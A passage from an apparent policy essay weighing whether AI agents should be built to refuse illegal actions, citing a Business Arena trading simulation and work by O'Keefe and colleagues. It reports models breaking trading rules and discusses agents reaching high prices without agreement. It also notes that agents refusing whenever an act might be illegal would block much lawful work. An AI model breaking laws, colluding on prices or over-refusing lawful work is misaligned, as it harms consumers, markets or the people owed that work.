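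The proposal is attractive because existing fines for breaking AI law fall on companies, and a fine paid by its owner doesn't affect an agent unless someone has made money part of its objective. A refusal is meant to work like a hard constraint, and it need not be expensive. In Business Arena, six strategies written by human experts made approvals a condition of trading and incurred no fines. The best of them finished with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average.

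Refusal would not have helped the weakest models, which apparently broke the rule without deciding to. It would not have settled the pricing experiments either, because, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out, high prices that firms reach without an agreement are largely legal in the major economies.

The main objection is that an agent often cannot tell what the law requires. A missing permit is a clear case, but many laws depend on what is "reasonable", and some conflict with each other or are unjust. If an agent refuses whenever an act might be illegal, it will block much lawful work, but if it refuses only when it is certain, it will allow many violations. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the problem by concentrating on core laws and high-stakes uses, and they point out that current models can read and reason about legal texts. But someone,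 such as the developer, still has to decide how likely a violation must be before the agent refuses, weighing the value of the work against the harm of a mistake.
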